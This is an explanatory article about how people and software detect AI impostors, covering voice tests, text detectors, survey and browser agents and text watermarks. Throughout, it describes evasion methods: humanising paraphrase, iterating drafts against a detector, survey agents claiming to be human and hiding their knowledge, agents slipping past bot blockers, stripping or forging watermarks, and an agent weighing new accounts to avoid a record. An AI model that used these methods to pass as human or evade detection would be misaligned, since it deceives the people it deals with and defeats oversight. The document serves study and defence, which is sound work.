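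No AI system passed. Listeners judged the humans to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but judged the AI systems to be human only 7% to 31% of the time. These figures imply a d′ of at least 1 for the most convincing system and up to 2.6 for the least convincing. The systems made sense and remembered what the other person had said almost as well as people did. They were recognizable mainly by how they sounded. Their rhythm was too regular, they put little stress on important words, and they rarely said "um" or audibly took a breath.

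A live call could be easier or harder to judge. The listeners could not ask questions, and the researchers had removed some useful clues by evening out the pauses and leaving out many human conversations with interruptions. But the listeners knew that some of the voices were artificial, which someone answering the phone may not suspect.

The game's data also end in September 2025, and this technology changes quickly. Developers could work directly on weaknesses such as missing breaths, so the 2025 result is not a good reason to trust one's ears now. The data do not cover video calls or cloned voices, which a listener may recognise as a relative's. The dating studio still hired people for video calls, which is weak evidence that live video remained harder to fake in 2026.

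### Does using AI help people recognise it?

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report the best human performance, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though software had paraphrased or "humanised" some of the AI articles to avoid detection. If the five made their mistakes independently, each would need about 93% accuracy for the group to do this well.

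In the speech test, too, the listeners who knew most about AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew least. But Jones and Bergen found no link between chatbot use and accuracy in any of their three experiments. Zhao and colleagues found such a link only when people were looking for GPT-5's answer. In that task, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week had stopped relying on length and paid more attention to punctuation and typing errors.

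These results may conflict less than they seem to. An article gives a reader much more evidence than a chat with messages of at most 300 characters. How people use AI may also matter. People who write with AI see how it expresses their own ideas, and they have a reason to study its style when they edit the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has less reason to notice its style. The persona in the chat experiments was also meant to avoid the style that frequent users would recognize.

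None of these studies randomly assigned people to use AI more or less, so careful readers may be more likely to take up AI for writing. Younger listeners also did better in the speech study, which makes its result harder to interpret.

### Why people seldom learn from their mistakes

One experiment did randomly assign people to practise with or without feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts that continued the same passage, one by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Each person judged 17 pairs, not counting attention checks. Half learned the right answer after each pair, and the rest saw their results only at the end.

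People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. These scores convert to a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without it, on the scale for a single text. In the earlier example, where one stranger in five is an impostor, a sensible receiver with the higher d′ would accept 45% of humans instead of 14%, but also 25% of impostors instead of 10%.

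When people got feedback, their odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair, but people without feedback did not improve. They tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one, and when they were completely certain, they were right less than half the time. Feedback largely removed this overconfidence. Again, how often people used AI made no difference.

Explanations without practice seem to help less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which training raised accuracy to only about 55% on texts by GPT-3, a much older model. Milička and colleagues note that only the version of that training with worked examples had a significant effect.

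It is uncertain how long the benefit of practice lasts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 news texts and fell after about 30, as people got tired and increasingly answered "fake". Participants judged only about two texts each on average, so this pattern depends on the few who kept going. The Czech experiment used one AI model in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to the next model. It might not, given the judges who still relied on length when they read GPT-5's answers.

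Most animals in the earlier examples get feedback automatically. A bird that eats a bad-tasting butterfly discovers its mistake within seconds, but a person who accepts an impostor often never does. If an AI on a dating app chats pleasantly for a week and then stops replying, its victim has no reason to suspect it wasn't a person who lost interest. Such encounters can even teach the wrong lesson, because each one feels like another successful conversation with a human. Someone who mistakes a human for an AI and breaks off contact rarely finds out either. Fraud victims eventually discover that they were cheated, but they may never know whether a person or a machine did it, or which clue they missed.

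Employers and platforms could supply some of the missing feedback with practice messages whose source they know. They would need to include messages from real people, or participants could get a perfect score by marking every message as AI. They would also need to update the AI examples whenever new models came out, so that people didn't train on the output of outdated ones.

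## Tells that machines can read

Software can often find differences between AI and human writing that people overlook, and it can use clues that people rarely see, such as the milliseconds between keystrokes. Each of these is a tell, an unintended by-product of how developers built the AI. The biology of mimicry suggests that a tell should fade once receivers know about it and reject whoever shows it, because the mimic's maker then gains by removing it. A tell should last longer if removing it is difficult or means building the mimic differently. The evidence only partly fits this prediction. Writing tells do disappear, sometimes from one model to the next, but new ones have usually replaced them.

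### How software recognises AI text

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and mostly choosing likely ones. AI text therefore tends to contain fewer unlikely words than human text, and a detector can check for this by using a language model to measure how probable a passage's words are. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, also rewords the passage slightly in several ways and checks how much less probable the new versions are. Rewording AI text usually lowers its probability a lot, because the AI had already picked probable words.

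Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that these methods work best with access to the model that wrote the text. Hager and colleagues ran DetectGPT on pairs of Turing-test chats, using a small, older model to calculate the probabilities. DetectGPT picked the human in 46% of pairs, no better than guessing.

Another approach is to train a classifier on texts labelled as human or AI, so that it learns whatever separates them. A third is to show the texts to a language model and ask which one a human wrote. Hager and colleagues found that the best AI judges they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, picked the human in 78% and 76% of pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that they class with the word-probability methods, got 89% of these pairs right.

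The two approaches failed on different chats. Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of pairs when the AI had no persona, but in only 59% when it had the persona that fooled people. The persona did not affect GPTZero, but GPTZero was right in only 59% of pairs with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which both AI judges recognised every time. GPTZero checks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and ELIZA is not a language model. An impostor built on a very different kind of AI might also evade it.

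### One detector, step by step

*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) describes a classifier simple enough to follow from start to finish. The texts came from an experiment in which 81 people each wrote two short pieces unaided, such as an apology or a wedding speech. Each person also edited four drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini to sound more like their own writing. Maier and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 one of each person's unaided texts and had the models write the same four pieces in that person's style.

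The detector first converts each text into 512 numbers, using a model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts to give similar numbers to texts by the same author. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a suspicion score. If the score is above zero, it labels the text as AI. Maier and colleagues found the weights using labelled texts by four-fifths of the participants and tested the detector on texts by the others, so it couldn't succeed by recognising the writing of participants it was trained on.

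The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If the scores for AI and human texts follow two bell curves of equal width, AUROC can be converted to d′, the sensitivity scale used for human judges. The formula is AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

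| Who wrote the text | AUROC | d′ | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.999 | 4.4 | 0.82 |
| o4-mini, edited by the participant | 0.971 | 2.7 | 0.57 |
| Opus 4.7, imitating the participant | 0.952 | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5, imitating the participant | 0.931 | 2.1 | 0.88 |

These d′ values are far above the 0.2 to 0.5 estimated for people judging short GPT-5 answers, although the people judged different texts. But a detector that must rarely mislabel human texts would still miss many machine-written ones. With a d′ of 2.1, a threshold that flags 1% of human texts would catch only about 41% of GPT-5.5's.

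The last column shows that much of the detector's success with GPT-5.5 came from the length of the model's texts, a fragile tell because an operator could easily vary it. Length helped very little with Opus 4.7, so the detector must have been picking up that model's style.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the difference between human and AI text limits how well any detector can perform. They measure this difference as total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a human writes something in the set and the probability that an AI does. TV is 0 if humans and AI write the same things equally often, and 1 if they never write the same thing.

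A detector picks out a set of texts to flag. If it flags a share x of human texts, it can flag at most x + TV of AI texts, and of course never more than all of them. Averaging this ceiling over every x from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. At TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. A detector that flags only 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts at TV = 0.1 and 51% at TV = 0.5.

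The formula doesn't specify how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it should shrink as models improve, and they found that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced text closer to human writing. But to make the calculation manageable, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups, which discards most of the information a detector would use.

Modern chatbots may not follow that trend either. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to give helpful, polished answers. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this second stage by having them continue the same human-written openings. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of continuations by the earlier versions and 98.5% by the later ones. GPTZero flagged 2.9%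 and 84.5%. Most of what these detectors pick up therefore seems to come from training a model to be a good assistant, and a model can become a better assistant without writing more like a person.

A receiver often has many texts from the same sender, such as all the posts on a social media account. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) responds to the limit by showing that the distance between human and AI collections approaches 1 as the number of texts grows, unless the two sources are identical. The number of texts needed for reliable detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources for a single text, so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

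If the scores for human and AI texts follow bell curves of equal width, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, meaning the averages are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Combining the scores of n independent texts from the same source multiplies d′ by √n. One text gives an AUROC of 0.57, while 64 texts give a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

However, one person's texts are not independent samples of human writing. Someone whose natural style looks like AI will look like AI in every message, so a detector that adds up the scores will assign higher confidence to the same wrong result. An impostor can also open new accounts to avoid building up a record, as the agent in the AISI case considered doing. More text therefore helps most with long-lived accounts and least with a first message from a stranger.

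### How long a writing tell lasts

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how well detectors work on text from new models. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed and had 23 model versions rewrite them. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released these versions between June 2023 and August 2026. The researchers then trained detectors on the rewrites, with each threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

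Detectors trained on text from the model version they were tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Usually, though, a new model's text appears before anyone can train a detector on it. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions tested this way, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. Tells lasted much longer in Alibaba's models, where a detector trained on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8. In general, the more two versions' vocabularies differed, the less well detection carried over from one to the other.

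These results support the prediction that individual tells are short-lived, but they don't suggest that detection caused them to disappear. If developers had been removing tells to avoid detectors, the newest models should be hard to catch even with a detector trained on them, but they aren't. The vocabulary probably changed as a side effect of new training. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so different tells had replaced the old ones.

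Most developers have little reason to disguise their models' writing style, since most chatbot users know they are talking to a machine. This weak pressure to disguise is similar to the relaxed selection on crude mimics.

Tells fade much faster when someone tries to remove them. Anand and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the models linked to the AI-like style, and suppressed it. The share of texts that Pangram flagged then fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, though it hardly changed for two others. Maier and colleagues had an AI agent revise five drafts 20 times each, using their detector's score as feedback. All five drafts started with scores firmly on the AI side, but two ended on the human side and a third came very close.

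*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been altered again to seem human. How well a detector catches ordinary AI text can therefore be a poor guide to how well it would catch impostors, whose operators have the strongest reason to remove tells.

### False accusations

Good commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%. At that rate, a conference with 1,000 human-written submissions would usually accuse nobody wrongly. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false flags by Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, though a test that small could easily miss a 1% error rate.

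Pangram flags text cautiously, so it also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. To avoid such misses, Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their own detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting one threshold for the 23 detectors as a group kept false flags about as low and missed only one in six.

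An outdated detector's flags can also become less reliable even if it flags no more humans than before. Suppose a journal receives 8,000 human abstracts and 2,000 AI rewrites, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, or 80. If it catches 99% of the rewrites, or 1,980, about 4% of the flagged abstracts are human. If everyone submitting rewrites switches to a new model, and the detector still flags 80 human abstracts but catches only 3.8% of the rewrites, or 76, more than half of the flagged abstracts are human.

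AI detectors have more trouble with mixed texts than with purely human ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found no false flags on abstracts from 2013–15. When an AI had lightly edited the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. If the rules allow AI to correct grammar but not to write the text, many of those flags would be false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but many more when it also counted the label "mixed" as AI use.

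The detectors don't always agree, either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 human and 10 of the second 500 AI or mixed, and nobody knows which detector was right about those 118 articles.

In a 2023 study that Nakajima and Mizuno cite, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that detectors falsely flagged non-native writers of English more often than native writers. It is unclear whether the best detectors still do. A rate of one false flag in 5,000 doesn't show who gets flagged most, and published PNAS abstracts are far more polished than a typical student's essay. Non-native writers could still be at a disadvantage because they have more reason to use AI for light editing.

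In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened submissions to one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4% of the track) without review.

### People who change their own style

If people are punished for sounding like AI, they have a reason to write differently, just as prinias benefit from laying eggs that cuckoo finches can't match. It is hard to tell whether people are doing this, because researchers usually take their human texts from before ChatGPT to be sure that people wrote them, and such texts can't show whether people's writing has changed since.

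Recent writing, if anything, looks more like AI than older writing does. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of published abstracts from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, while neither flagged any from 2013–15. Many of the flagged writers probably used AI, and others may have picked up its phrases from what they read. Some writers may also be avoiding AI-like phrases, but the overall figures wouldn't show it.

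Deliberately changing one's style also seems difficult. In the data that Maier and colleagues used, participants tried to make o4-mini's drafts sound like themselves, but closed only 24% of the gap between the draft and their own unaided writing. The detector still identified the result as AI with an AUROC of 0.971. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which wrote from scratch with one short sample to copy, closed 71% to 75% of the gap, so one sample is enough for a fairly close copy of somebody's style. This doesn't show that AI is better than people at writing in their own voice, because the participants had the handicap of starting from someone else's draft.

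Even writers who can change their style may be avoiding outdated tells. Dropping a word because GPT-4 overused it helps little if detectors now look for the habits of GPT-5.6.

### AI survey respondents

Online surveys pay people small sums to answer questions, which gives operators a reason to send AI agents instead. Researchers used to filter out simple bots and careless people with attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It ran on o4-mini, had an invented age, income and education, and remembered its earlier answers. When instructed to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, the agent always typed 17.

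Knowing too much was a possible tell. The agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. But it partly hid its knowledge to suit its persona, getting only 30% right when it posed as someone who hadn't finished high school.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that finishing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks respondents' devices and tracks their behaviour across many surveys. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Their letter was rejected by PNAS, which had published Westwood's study. Their objection is still fair, because Westwood didn't test whether the agent could keep an account.

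In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. They kept the five that many or most agents failed but hardly any people did. The best test flagged typing that was too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, or unusual pasting. Others used instructions that only a machine would see, or questions that AI can answer but most people can't.

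| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents working alone | 100% | 100% |
| Agents whose designers didn't know the tests | 100% | 100% |

The failure rate on a platform is not the same as its share of AI agents, because people at home may also fail by pasting text or looking up answers, which in-person participants had little chance to do. Zhang and colleagues also chose the five tests partly because those participants seldom failed them, so the true false positive rate may be somewhat above 2.4%.

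The tests can also miss people who use AI for only some of their answers. When a human helped one of the commercial agents, ChatGPT Atlas, only 67% of its surveys failed the tests. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Many may have been consulting a chatbot, though people also copy and paste for other reasons.

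Response times are a less certain clue. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time experiment. Several had response times that closely resembled simulated ones drawn from a bell curve, with each trial independent of the last. These participants may have been AI bots, but nobody confirmed this.

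### Agents that use a web browser

An AI agent that shops or books flights through an ordinary browser can look like a person to a website. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven such agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and write a forum post on a test website. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly than any agent. Their mouse pointers moved across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the next click. Many agents also scrolled in sudden jumps.

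A classifier using these behavioural clues made almost no mistakes when it had trained on all three tasks. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.99, but it fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task the classifier hadn't seen. Adding technical details about the browser and computer raised this to at least 0.93, but those details partly reflected the particular machines in the study.

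Websites may be using much weaker defences. When Wang and colleagues switched on free AI-blocking tools from Cloudflare, a large web security company, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that older detectors fail partly because they weren't trained to recognize AI agents. The researchers trained four detectors to tell humans from traditional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by an agent running on Claude. Three of the detectors accepted 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers retrained detectors with AI agents as a third category, the detectors caught every session, even when the agent's mouse movements were copied from real people.

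Detection may work less well on ordinary websites than it did in that test. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, whereas the agent's recordings came from other tasks. Detection still worked after Choudhary and colleagues removed the clues most closely tied to the task, but the human and agent recordings came from different sources.

### Tells that are costly to remove

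A language model needs time to work out each step, so an agent's pauses might be a lasting tell. Choudhary and colleagues designed several measures to capture those pauses, but could drop them without missing any agents. The useful clues came from the software that operates the browser, which doesn't produce the same stream of signals as a physical mouse. Agents can also control the computer in other ways, but the test didn't include agents that do. Many agents share the browser software, so the tell is common now, but the software's developers could remove it from all of them with one update.

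Behavioural tells vary between studies. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes the agent Skyvern's mouse and keyboard use as human-like, while Wang and colleagues found that its pointer jumped from click to click. The two teams may have tested different versions or measured movement differently. In either case, website operators can't assume that a tell from one study will work on the next version of an agent.

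Cost offers better protection, at least for now. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert to build an agent, and let the expert study their tests and practise on the survey. The finished agent was never caught, though its designer didn't try to beat one of the five tests, Google's reCAPTCHA. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. In the entry-cost model, k/v would be above 6, so nobody would use the agent to make money. But computing could become cheaper, and someone who wants to distort an opinion poll might be willing to pay $6 for each answer.

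The same experiment suggests that tells last longer when they are kept secret. When designers didn't know the tests, all their agents failed, because a designer can't remove a tell without knowing what it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to vary their tests and keep inventing new ones. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because people who are wrongly rejected need to know what the detector found to challenge it. Anyone who learns that can use it to build a better impostor.

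## Watermarks: a mark the imitator's maker puts in

A watermark also relies on secrecy, but it is added on purpose. The company that makes an AI model hides a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, and only someone with the right key can read it. A new model can carry the same mark as the old one, so receivers don't have to keep looking for new tells. The weakness is that the imitator's own maker has to put the mark in. A cuckoo that laid eggs with a bright red dot would soon have no descendants, because warblers would reject the eggs. By the same reasoning, watermarks should work well for honest uses of AI but poorly against deliberate impostors.

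### How a key can choose words

At each step, software picks the next word at random according to the language model's probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, a formula calculates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words.

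The numbers look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation for every word of a finished text and check whether the writer kept choosing the words the key favoured. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes the French AI company's own watermark, compares this to a series of coin tosses that a formula produces from a secret starting number. The series looks like tosses of a fair coin, but anyone who knows the number can reproduce it. A real coin would match 12 of those tosses by chance only once in 4,096 tries.

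The easiest version to score dates from 2023. For each position in the text, the key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and the software makes the favoured ones somewhat more likely. A person who knows nothing of the key should use favoured words about half the time. Suppose a text of 200 words contains 120 favoured ones. The expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07, so the score is

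z = (120 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.83

Unmarked text would score this high about one time in 430. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts has a threshold of 2.33, so it would flag this text. If 60% of the words in a 400-word text were favoured, the score would be 4, which unmarked text would reach about one time in 30,000.

### Aaronson's proposal and SynthID-Text

A watermark that makes some words more likely changes what the model writes. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that an image has room for a mark because it contains noise the eye can't see, whereas readers notice almost any change to a sentence. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way around this problem, in which the key replaces the random numbers used to pick each word and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

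For each candidate word, the key and the preceding words produce a number u between 0 and 1. If the model gave that word probability p, the software calculates u^(1/p) and picks the word with the highest result. For example, if "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and a u of 0.5, it gets 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32. If "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and a u of 0.7, it gets 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Different preceding words would produce different values of u, and over many sentences the model would choose "grey" 40% of the time, as it would have without a watermark.

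The detector recalculates u for each word in the text and adds up −ln(1 − u), which is large when u is close to 1. A human writer's choices don't depend on u, so human text averages 1 per word. Where the model had two equally likely words to choose from, its choice averages 1.5. Where only one word would do, the average is also 1, so that word gives no evidence of the watermark. Anthropic's example is a sentence giving the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where "Mathematica" is the only right word after "Principia".

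SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each word through a knockout tournament instead. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and uses the key to score them, and the higher-scoring word of each pair goes through to the next round. The detector then looks for words with unusually high scores. When DeepMind watermarked some of the responses from its chatbot Gemini, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its model Claude.

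Aaronson's method tends to give the same answer to a user who asks the same question twice, because the same preceding words always produce the same numbers. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, leaves part of each choice to ordinary chance, which makes answers more varied but weakens the mark. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) proved that for some long, predictable and heavily edited texts, a detector could still find Aaronson's mark but no test could find textGrain's. Mistral keeps several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request. It reports detecting 91–95% of passages of 256 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models work with) with a target of one false positive in 1,000, and says that comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain did worse.

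When a detector finds one of these marks, it is better evidence than a tell. Goedecke notes that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark. Someone who naturally writes like an AI therefore has less to fear from a watermark detector than from commercial detectors that look for AI-like style.

### Why editing does so much damage

To check a word, the detector needs the words before it as well. SynthID-Text and textGrain both use the four preceding tokens, according to Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*. Changing a single word can therefore spoil five positions, its own and the next four. If someone changes a quarter of the words, scattered at random, a position stays intact only if its own word and the four before it all survive. The share of intact positions is

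0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

This calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from any company, but *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) uses the same rule to simulate scattered edits.

In the 200-word text with 120 favoured words, only 24% of the 20 extra favoured words remain, so the expected count falls to about 105 and the score to 0.67. A quarter of human texts score that high. Getting back to a score of 2.83 would take about 18 times as much text, or roughly 3,600 words.

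Edits weaken the watermark less if they are close together. Replacing a single block of 50 words leaves 146 of the 200 positions intact, and the score drops only to about 2.1.

A watermark that depended on just one preceding word would hold up better, since 0.75² = 56% of positions would survive the scattered edits. But some pairs of words are very common in English, and Dao and colleagues found that some keys happen to favour them, which makes the detector flag too much human writing. Using more preceding words mostly fixes this but makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

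A watermark can survive editing well enough to have a high AUROC and still go undetected in many individual texts, so the results in *ByteMark* (2026) need not contradict the points above. SynthID-Text and three other watermarks, including the paper's own, still had an AUROC above 0.95 after random deletion of 15% of the words. But an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.3, at which a detector that flags 1% of human texts would catch only half of the marked ones.

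### Who marks their text and who may check

By 2024 OpenAI had a working text watermark but had chosen not to release it. The large companies changed their policies in 2026, when an EU rule began to require machine-readable marks on AI output.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Where chatbot text carries the mark | Worldwide | The EU, for eligible users |
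| Developers who build on the models | On for all supported models | Off unless the developer turns it on |
| Who may use the detector | Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

Anthropic first watermarked text from models launched on or after 2 August. It marks text in every region because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the mark to one. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that users cannot turn the mark off. Anthropic has since extended it to older models, which are listed in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. In six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

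On 5 October, OpenAI announced textGrain, a text watermark to be added to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because it could miss marks or give false positives.

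Neither company's list includes a dating-app user or an open-source maintainer who doubts a message. Aaronson told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detectors for the public. The companies have been more open with other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a tool that lets anyone check whether an image or a sound recording came from OpenAI.

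Even if text detectors were public, people wouldn't know which one to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, each marking the output with its own keys. Someone checking a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors.

### How well detection works

OpenAI tested textGrain with a target of 1% false positives. According to Rijo, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words.

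After someone changed a quarter of the words, detection fell to 17%. That figure isn't directly comparable with 80% or 95%, because detection after editing also depends on passage length. If scattered changes to a quarter of the words left 24% of the signal, detection under a simple bell-curve model would be about 6% for 200 tokens and 8% for 400. OpenAI's 17% is higher, which could be because the passages were longer or the changes were close together.

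Even 150 words is long for the messages in which people meet impostors. The chat experiments limited messages to 300 characters, or about 50 words, and a first message on a dating app may have ten. Code is also difficult because it often has to be exact, and Anthropic says it generally carries less of the mark than other text.

A watermark detector can also exceed its 1% false positive target because a company uses one key for everything, while the usual mathematical guarantee covers only the average over all possible keys. Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys on each of several watermarks. With their reconstruction of textGrain, the average false positive rate was 1%, but on the worst collection of texts, 4.5% of keys had a rate above 1.5%. They suggest setting the threshold so that an average key flags only 0.0025% of human texts, which makes a key that exceeds the 1% target very unlikely.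 On 1,000-token passages, this stricter detector still caught 99.9% of textGrain's marked text, though stricter detection generally misses more marked text as passages get shorter.

SynthID-Text did much worse in one test. Its main detector has no formula for the threshold, so Dao and colleagues set it using a sample of ordinary web text. The detector then flagged more than a third of a collection of unwatermarked Python code. Google and Anthropic may use a different threshold for code, or a different detector, but neither has published the details. *Watermarks Without Verification* objects that, for now, nobody outside the two companies can check their claims about their watermarks.

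### Removing, avoiding and forging a mark

The surest way to remove a watermark is to have another AI rewrite or translate the text, because the second model chooses the new words without the first model's key. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely but that a full rewrite will. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports that OpenAI called bypassing its earlier watermark "trivial". One trick was to have the model insert special characters between the words and to delete them afterwards. The watermark's word choices had depended on those characters, so the detector could no longer repeat the calculation.

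An operator can also avoid the mark. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (a model whose maker publishes its internal numbers, or weights) controls the software that picks the words and can leave the key out. Researchers have built watermarks into the weights, which Dao and colleagues say users cannot easily disable. But developers have to choose to do this, and it won't change copies people have already downloaded. An operator using OpenAI's models may not need to change anything, because textGrain is off by default for developers.

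Forgery means putting a watermark on text so that a person seems to have used AI. If the watermark depends on only the one preceding word, a forger can collect a lot of the model's output, find which word pairs are unusually common, and write with those pairs. Sadasivan and colleagues did this in 2023. If the watermark depends on four preceding words, the forger has far more combinations to learn.

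A forger can save effort by getting a real mark from Claude. Anthropic says that every word of a translation by Claude is Claude's choice, so the translation carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. Somebody who wanted to discredit a letter could have Claude rephrase it, then circulate the new version as the original. Anyone who relied on the detector would wrongly conclude that Claude wrote the letter, even though the detector had correctly identified Claude's wording.

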